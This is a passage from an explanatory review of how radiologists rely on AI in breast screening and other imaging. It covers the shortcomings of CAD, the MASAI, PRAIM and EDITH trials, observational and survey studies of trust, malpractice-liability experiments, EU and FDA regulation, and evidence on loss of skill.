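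These studies provide only indirect evidence about radiology reports. In one, specialists in hospital records treated the AI's billing codes as a "rough draft" that they had to check and correct. Strong and colleagues warn that drafts can create hidden checking work and encourage people to approve them passively. Time saved alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because a radiologist who stops checking drafts will also finish sooner.

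Omissions are likely to be the hardest errors to catch. A radiologist can look for a 12-millimetre nodule that the draft describes in the left lung, but if the draft leaves a nodule out, she will find it only if she examines the image as carefully as she would have without the draft. The British readers who searched less carefully when AI had marked nothing are a reason to worry that she won't.

A radiologist who checks AI-drafted reports has to catch enough errors that fewer remain than she would make herself. Suppose ten of 100 drafts contain a serious error, and she would make three such errors if she wrote all 100 reports. If she added no errors of her own, she would have to catch at least eight of the ten for the drafts to be safer. A hospital could measure how many she catches by planting errors in drafts for archived scans. It could also have her read the image and record her findings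 before she sees the draft, which would protect her independent judgment but save less time.

### Which proposals have support

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust. Most of these relied on what people said about themselves, with 41 using questionnaires or similar self-reports. Only 17 observed behaviour, and only six used a measure of calibration, such as how often people trusted the AI when it was correct. (Some used more than one method.)

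The most common result was more trust, reported in some form by 28 of the 57 studies. In 11, trust or reliance seemed to match the AI's competence. Ten found harmful effects, such as accepting wrong recommendations or dismissing useful alerts, and five found mixed effects or none. Strong and colleagues caution that higher trust is not evidence of appropriate reliance, and that the studies differ too much to judge from these counts how well AI assistance works.

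The review's evidence on explanations and displays of uncertainty is also mixed. Of the 53 studies that examined these features, 38 reported that they made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnosis. But 22 found that the format mattered, and that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI. In at least one experiment, explanations helped clinicians both accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, so design can in principle improve both.

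Among the proposals for radiology, marking the suspicious region with a box has the best support. Boxes helped physicians use correct advice in the largest of these experiments, and in a small one they also seemed to help radiologists deal with wrong advice. They are useful partly because radiologists can check what they mark. Heatmaps that highlight the wrong place and descriptions that don't reflect the program's actual reasons have much less support, though designers might call these explanations too.

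Confidence displays are promising, but the mammography zones need a larger test that reports separately on the cases where the AI is wrong. Introductory training improves what radiologists know about a program, and hospitals have good reason to provide it, but the Dutch study does not show that it improves their decisions. Strong and colleagues found better results in studies that trained people, especially novices, to use a particular tool.

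Feedback has the weakest support, although neither experiment tested Jorritsma and colleagues' proposal to give radiologists separate performance figures for each type of lesion. Participants in the prostate study received only overall figures. Some complained that the program did poorly in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. Separate figures for that zone could have shown them whether their doubts were justified and how far to rely on the program elsewhere.

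## What AI-supported breast screening shows about the need for individual trust

A screening service might perform well with AI even if its radiologists are poor judges of when to trust the AI. The service decides what the radiologists see and how many people read each mammogram, and a second reader or a consensus meeting can correct a radiologist who has followed a wrong suggestion. Large studies in Sweden and Germany have tested such arrangements on real patients. When these studies began in 2021, American radiologists had been using software to help read mammograms for more than 20 years, mostly with disappointing results.

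### Why CAD disappointed

The US Food and Drug Administration first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. Radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. CAD was supposed to work like a second reader. In Europe, two people usually read each mammogram, and *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed whether one radiologist with CAD could do as well as two without it.

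Fenton and colleagues studied American mammography centres from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used CAD. A 2011 study found that CAD led to more recalls without raising sensitivity or changing the size or stage of the invasive cancers that radiologists found. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues also found little or no benefit from CAD.

Weak software explains much of this. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test on 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a normal screening result. CAD marked the right place in 16 of the 31. It also put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer, and averaged 2.8 marks per woman. At that rate, a radiologist who screened 1,000 women, six of them with cancer, would see more than 460 marks for every woman with cancer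 and would be right to dismiss nearly all of them.

But if radiologists had ignored every mark, CAD would have wasted their time without changing their diagnoses, so recalls probably rose because they acted on false marks. In the same test, 19 radiologists read the mammograms with and without CAD. With it, they caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. If they had worked without CAD and recalled extra women at random until false alarms rose by the same amount, they would have caught about 38% of the cancers. More than half of the gain could therefore have come from recalling more women, and the rest from the marks.

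Better judgment would still have helped, because CAD marked ten of the 11 cancers that reviewers classed as the original readers' errors. Nobody knows how much misuse contributed in ordinary clinics. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) notes that many researchers had studied CAD's accuracy but largely overlooked how clinics used it.

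### How MASAI divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard double reading or reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, so about nine in ten women in the AI-supported group had one reader instead of two.

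The radiologists knew the program's risk score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, they read the images first without marks and then with the suspicious areas marked. The other 70% of mammograms had no marks, so false marks could not distract the radiologists reading them. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, the researchers told radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. By making recall the default, the researchers had already decided how far radiologists should rely on the program for these women.

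The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow quickly after the mammogram, but others were visible on it. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis, so a service that finds more cancers at screening without reducing the number of interval cancers may not help women much.

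Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
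| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading. The researchers set the limit at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), or roughly 82 interval cancers against 93. The upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its target. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that it did.

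The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would still have risen to about 78% if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding and treating a cancer one screening round earlier can help a woman only if it would otherwise have harmed her.

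### How the same result can hide different readers

MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening service. Its main results can't show whether radiologists relied on the AI in the right cases, because different patterns of reliance can produce the same totals.

Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the program gives 64 of them a score of 10 and the other 16 a lower score. These numbers are realistic. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Two services might then find these cancers:

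| | Of 64 with a score of 10 | Of 16 with a lower score | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readers | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Deferential readers | 62 | 2 | 64 |

Both services have a sensitivity of 80%, but the independent readers find half of the cancers that the program rates lower, while the deferential readers find only an eighth.

The difference would show if the program got worse. Suppose, after a change of scanner, it gives a score of 10 to only 48 of the 80 cancers. If the readers find the same proportion of cancers at each score as before, the independent readers will find 58 cancers and the deferential ones about 50. A service whose radiologists rely on the program too much can therefore perform well for years, as long as the program stays good.

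### How German radiologists responded to alerts

The German PRAIM study recorded more about individual decisions. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Each mammogram was read by two of the study's 119 radiologists, who could each choose whether to use an AI program made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

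The program tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed an alert only if the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The program provided no assessment of the remaining mammograms, which it could not classify with confidence.

Radiologists who used AI found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have become dangerous.

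These estimates depend on a statistical correction, because the AI group contained too many easy mammograms. The worklist showed which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together, and because consensus conferences were easier if everyone had used the same viewer.

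The researchers changed their analysis plan to account for the normal tags and for which radiologists had read each mammogram. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the correction more than doubled the apparent benefit. The method passed several checks, including correctly finding almost no effect from a placebo, but it can't fully correct for other reasons a radiologist chose one viewer over the other. A randomised trial such as MASAI avoids this problem.

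PRAIM's record of the alerts is more useful for the question of trust. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them:

| Outcome of the alert | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected it | 1,156 |
| Radiologist accepted it, but no recall followed | 536 |
| Radiologist accepted it, and the recall found no cancer | 337 |
| Radiologist accepted it, and the recall found cancer | 204 |

The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, or 48%. Of these, 873 led to no cancer diagnosis. Accepting them was not necessarily over-reliance, because in the German programme a radiologist who calls a mammogram suspicious sends it to a consensus conference before any recall. Over 60% of the women with these 873 alerts were never recalled. A radiologist can sensibly accept a doubtful alert if she knows that her colleagues will look at it too.

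PRAIM also recorded the radiologist's judgment before and after each alert, as Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance require. What is missing is the true diagnosis for the 1,156 women whose alerts she rejected. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for it in two to three years of follow-up. If 20 of these women turn out to have had cancer, radiologists will have accepted 204 of 224 correct alerts, or 91%. If 100 did, the figure will be only 67%. (This leaves out any cancers among the 536 women whose accepted alerts led to no recall.)

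The normal tags are a better place to look for automation bias, because a wrong tag could reassure a radiologist who would otherwise have found a cancer. Radiologists in the AI group did sometimes overrule the tags, sending 8,032 tagged mammograms to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. But they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram, compared with 30 seconds on one the program did not classify.

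In the control group, the program would have tagged 107,164 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 25 of them, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the tagged mammograms, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

This gap is only weak evidence that the tags made radiologists less careful. The numbers are small enough that it could be due to chance, and a radiologist who noticed something suspicious on a tagged mammogram may have switched to her usual software. The radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women with normal tags than the control group did, so they weren't accepting the tags automatically.

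### Deciding before seeing the AI's result

Services have also found more cancers without asking radiologists to weigh AI output while they read. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a mammogram went to a consensus conference if its AI score passed a set level, even if neither radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The radiologist and the AI could complement each other even though the radiologist had no opportunity to trust the AI too much or too little.

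The Korean study AI-STREAM tested the opposite arrangement, in which a single radiologist read each mammogram with AI marks to help. She had no second reader to correct her, so more depended on how she used the marks. Cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. These studies differ too much to show which arrangement is better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using its own pooled average of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM.

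The British EDITH trial should allow a more direct comparison. The Department of Health and Social Care announced it in February 2025 (*World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*), with plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Recruitment started in Cambridge in November 2026 (NHS England, *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*), so there are no results yet.

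ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registration, describes three groups. In the first, two people read each mammogram as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and assesses each mammogram after the first reader has. In the third, AI assesses each mammogram first, then one person reads the low-risk mammograms and two people read the high-risk ones. These readers all know the AI's assessment, and mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration. People make the final decisions in every group.

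EDITH's researchers hope to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also study reader behaviour, including how it varies with experience, time on task and AI program. But the two AI groups also differ in the number of human readers, so a difference in their results would not by itself show the effect of seeing the AI's assessment first.

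### What supporters of each view can claim

These studies most strongly support giving AI and radiologists separate tasks. MASAI used the AI score to decide how many people read each mammogram, and the service kept its specificity with little more than half the readings. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read, and the service would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. However, at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both studies, so neither tested the AI working alone.

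MASAI also supports the case for AI assistance. Removing the second reader from most mammograms saves work but can hardly explain why more cancers were found. Radiologists more likely found them because of how they responded to the AI's scores and marks, or because they were instructed to recall the women at highest risk. In PRAIM, 204 women received a diagnosis after an alert led a radiologist to change her mind. Radiologists still had to judge the AI's advice in these cases, and they usually did so well enough for the service to benefit.

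Advocates of appropriate trust can add that both services followed some of their advice. In PRAIM, the program gave no result when its confidence was low, and in both studies radiologists read the images before they saw any marks. But neither study compared two displays of the same program or reported how much the radiologists trusted it, so the results could be better than CAD's only because the software is better.

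Advocates of measuring reliance can't claim that it improved either service, but they can argue that it would show managers whether the radiologists could still find cancers if the program started to miss them. Managers can't learn this from detection rates. Such changes do happen. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography program at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care, its scores had shifted enough that they had to reset its thresholds. Radiologists who deferred to the program would be unlikely to catch the cancers it had begun to miss, so their service would depend on its managers to notice such a shift.

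## How working conditions, liability and regulation affect reliance

Until managers notice such a shift, patients depend on radiologists to check the program's output. How carefully a radiologist checks depends partly on things interface designers don't control, such as how many images she has to read that day and how a court would judge her if she overruled the program and was wrong.

### One hospital, three responses to AI

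Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work and took notes on over 1,000 cases. One department diagnosed lung cancer, another diagnosed breast cancer, and the third estimated bone age in children whose growth or puberty was delayed.

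Each of the three departments had its own AI program with good published results. The radiologists formed an opinion before they looked at the program's answer, which came without reasons. The answer differed from their opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed in each department.

| Department | What radiologists could check the answer against | What they usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Many thin CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Investigated, and regularly changed their diagnosis |
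| Breast cancer | Mammograms, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | Glanced at the marked area and kept their diagnosis |
| Bone age | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their estimate |

The lung radiologists checked each of the program's marks by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices and comparing earlier scans. One of them found that the program had marked three areas he had not flagged. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the program crashed, a colleague put the case aside and telephoned the technician, then reluctantly reported the case without the program.

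The breast radiologists each read more than 100 patients' images a day, spending under three minutes on each patient. One said of the program's output, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." The bone age radiologists used a textbook that showed one standard image for each year of age, but the program gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, and they couldn't tell which bones it had used. When they disagreed with the program, looking at the X-ray again seldom settled the question.

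Attitudes to AI do not explain the difference, because all three departments were positive about adopting it. Opinions of the particular programs did differ. A lung radiologist called hers "mission-critical", while a breast radiologist said hers wasn't helping anybody. But these opinions could be a result of how the radiologists had used the programs as well as a cause, since a radiologist who has time to investigate a mark is more likely to discover that it was right than one who dismisses it in seconds.

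Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether radiologists investigate depends on how much the program can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can consult. Designers can influence the first, but the other two depend mainly on staffing and the type of scan.

The quality of the programs may also have mattered. The breast program often marked scars and harmless calcifications that had been there for years, so quick dismissal may usually have been correct. The researchers lacked long-term patient outcomes and could not say which department used AI best. They argue that accepting or ignoring AI without reflection is close to automation. This is fair for unthinking acceptance but not for ignoring the program, because the radiologist then does the work alone.

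Using AI took extra time in every department, even on simple cases, although vendors tend to promote it as a way to save time. The study does not report how much extra time it took. If checking the program's marks added one minute per patient, a breast radiologist who sees 100 patients a day would need another hour and 40 minutes. If a manager buys the program for speed and shortens the time per patient, radiologists will no longer have the time that the lung radiologists had when they used their program well.

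### What radiologists say they trust

For *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (2024), Högberg, Larsson and Lång sent a questionnaire to the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021. Of the 47 radiologists who replied, 25 (53.2%) said they would trust AI assessments of screening mammograms to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 (38.3%) were uncertain, and four (8.5%) would trust them to a low or somewhat low degree.

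In their comments, the radiologists often put conditions on their trust. One would trust AI on easy cases, but less when the breast tissue was hard to assess. Another thought that only a few systems were good enough. Others wanted to test a system on their own images first, or to see proof that it worked with their mammography equipment. Lee and See would want people to set much the same conditions.

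The radiologists also said what information would help them decide how far to trust AI. Most wanted to know about the images developers had used to train it (76.6%) and what in a mammogram had caused the risk score (74.5%). Only 36.2% thought information about the code or algorithms would help.

The questionnaire did not define trust, so respondents may have understood the word differently. Nearly half had never used AI at work and had to imagine how they would respond. Högberg and colleagues found no significant link between trust and either experience with AI or self-rated knowledge of it, but with 47 replies they could have detected only a fairly strong link.

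Self-reports also cannot show whether radiologists would follow AI in the right cases. Two-thirds of the respondents thought they could judge whether an AI assessment was correct, but in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists often made wrong assessments when the supposed AI was wrong. Some Swedish radiologists commented that inexperienced colleagues risked being overconfident in AI. If radiologists each think the risk applies to others, a survey will underestimate it.

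Newer research has the same limitation. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions with nine radiology specialists and seven residents, who all agreed that AI can only help people who guide and supervise it. Their agreement doesn't show how closely they would supervise a program when busy.

### How the law can reward over-reliance

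The person in charge may also have to answer for a missed diagnosis. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if AI contributed to harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. A radiologist in the American hospital asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" She was cautious because she would still be responsible.

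Liability can affect whether a radiologist follows a program's recommendation, even if her opinion of the program stays the same. Sánchez describes how she could be blamed for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one. If one of these risks seems greater, she has a reason to make the choice that avoids it, whatever she thinks of the program.

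Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors might see such cases. In one experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist:

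| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged her more harshly if the AI had found the abnormality. This may be partly because an AI flag makes a missed abnormality look obvious. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about malpractice long before today's AI, on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once jurors can see it. Usually somebody points out the abnormality only after the patient has come to harm, whereas an AI flag shows that it was detectable at the time.

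Suppose that, without AI, fear of losing in court makes a radiologist order another scan whenever she puts the chance of a bleed at 4% or more. If she missed a bleed that an AI had flagged, she would be about 1.3 times as likely to lose the case (72.9% against 56.3%), so the same fear would lower her threshold to about 3%. A patient with a 3.5% chance of a bleed, after taking the flag into account, would then get a scan only because of the added legal risk, even though the radiologist thought the flag was probably false. Among 1,000 such patients, the flag would be a false alarm for 965.

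Patients bear much of the burden of this caution. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests.

Telling participants about the AI's errors reduced the penalty for overruling it, though by much less in the cancer case. A radiologist could present even stronger figures in her defence in screening, because perhaps only one in twenty of the AI's flags there is correct. But her hospital would have to know the AI's error rate among its own patients, and a court would have to hear about it.

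Error rates can also encourage the opposite kind of reliance. When participants learned that the AI was wrong about only 1% of the scans it cleared, 34.0% sided against the radiologist who, like the AI, had missed the bleed. That was a smaller share than when she missed it without AI. A radiologist who knew this would have less legal reason to search unmarked images carefully, and the British eye-tracking study suggests that radiologists may already search them too little.

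### Reading twice

A change in workflow might reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with AI. In a second experiment, 282 people read about a patient who suffered permanent brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% if the radiologist had read it once without AI and again with it.

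The lower figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the first experiment, which used the same hypothetical case. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that an independent first reading could remove most of the legal penalty. But Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, that reading twice takes longer, which would be hardest for the breast radiologists who have under three minutes per patient. AJMC also points out that no one knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist's defence when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

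Juries are not the only people who seem to favour doctors who follow AI. In Germany, courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, and had either followed or rejected the AI's advice. The American adults rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

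| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. These results replicate the pattern that *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found among 2,000 American adults. The German physicians also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31). A radiologist might therefore feel pressure to follow AI even in a country without malpractice juries, although an experiment about drug doses is only indirect evidence for image reading.

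All these participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Bernstein says his team recruited "only everyday people", as quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). That suits a study of juries but does not show how radiologists respond to the risk. Sánchez describes the idea that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. The closest evidence is the small pilot study in which wrong AI results influenced radiologists less when they expected the hospital to delete those results.

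Real cases may soon provide better evidence. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

### What regulators ask of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also help these people remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. Another article requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

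These duties do not yet apply to makers of medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification. Those products include most diagnostic imaging software.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision-support software deals with over-reliance less directly. It explains a 2016 exemption from Congress for some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so radiology AI remains a regulated device even if radiologists can review the basis of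 its recommendations.

Sánchez describes a trial that gives reason to doubt that a lecture on automation bias would be enough for a hospital to meet a duty of awareness. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half then saw a language model's unaltered suggestions on six written cases, while the other half saw suggestions with serious errors in three of the six. The second group reasoned less accurately. Training did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

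A radiologist who has been taught about automation bias may still not know which of today's unmarked mammograms contains a cancer. She might also overcorrect and reject good advice. Regulators could get better evidence by asking hospitals how often their radiologists catch errors planted among archived images.

Regulators could also set rules for the workflow. The hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied followed regulatory guidelines that required radiologists to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. This protected their independence but didn't give them more time to think about disagreements, and the breast radiologists still dismissed most of what the program then showed them.

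Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists might investigate AI results more often if they had to explain why they overruled them. Such a rule could backfire by making agreement the quicker choice for a hurried radiologist, who would have to write a justification only when she disagrees. The opinion article that Sánchez cites recommends recording reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing, which avoids this imbalance but takes more time. Either policy would contradict Schiaffino and colleagues' advice that radiologists may overrule AI without giving a reason.

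### Losing the skill to disagree

A right to override AI is useful only to someone who can recognise its errors, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. Sánchez found direct evidence on this only from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

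The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, so differences in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. Nobody has shown the same effect in radiology.

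If radiologists do lose skill, measures of reliance could hide it. In a hypothetical example, a program misses 40 cancers, 30 of which a radiologist would recognise unaided. After a year of using the program, she would recognise only 24. Both times, she wrongly defers to the program on a third of the cancers she would have recognised, so this measure of reliance stays the same even though she catches 16 cancers instead of 20.

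| | First year | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers she would recognise unaided | 30 | 24 |
| Cancers the program talks her out of | 10 | 8 |
| Cancers she reports | 20 | 16 |

She now misses four more cancers but has fewer cases of over-reliance, because she makes fewer correct judgments that the program could overturn. Her relative self-reliance, as Schemmer and colleagues define it, is still two-thirds. A hospital that tracked only these measures would think nothing had gone wrong, or even that she had improved.

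To detect the loss, the hospital would need to record how many cancers she finds unaided each year and compare the figures. The independent first readings that seemed to help radiologists in front of mock jurors would provide this record, if the hospital saved them. A junior doctor who has used the program since her first day has no earlier record, so the hospital would have to test her against radiologists who learned without it.
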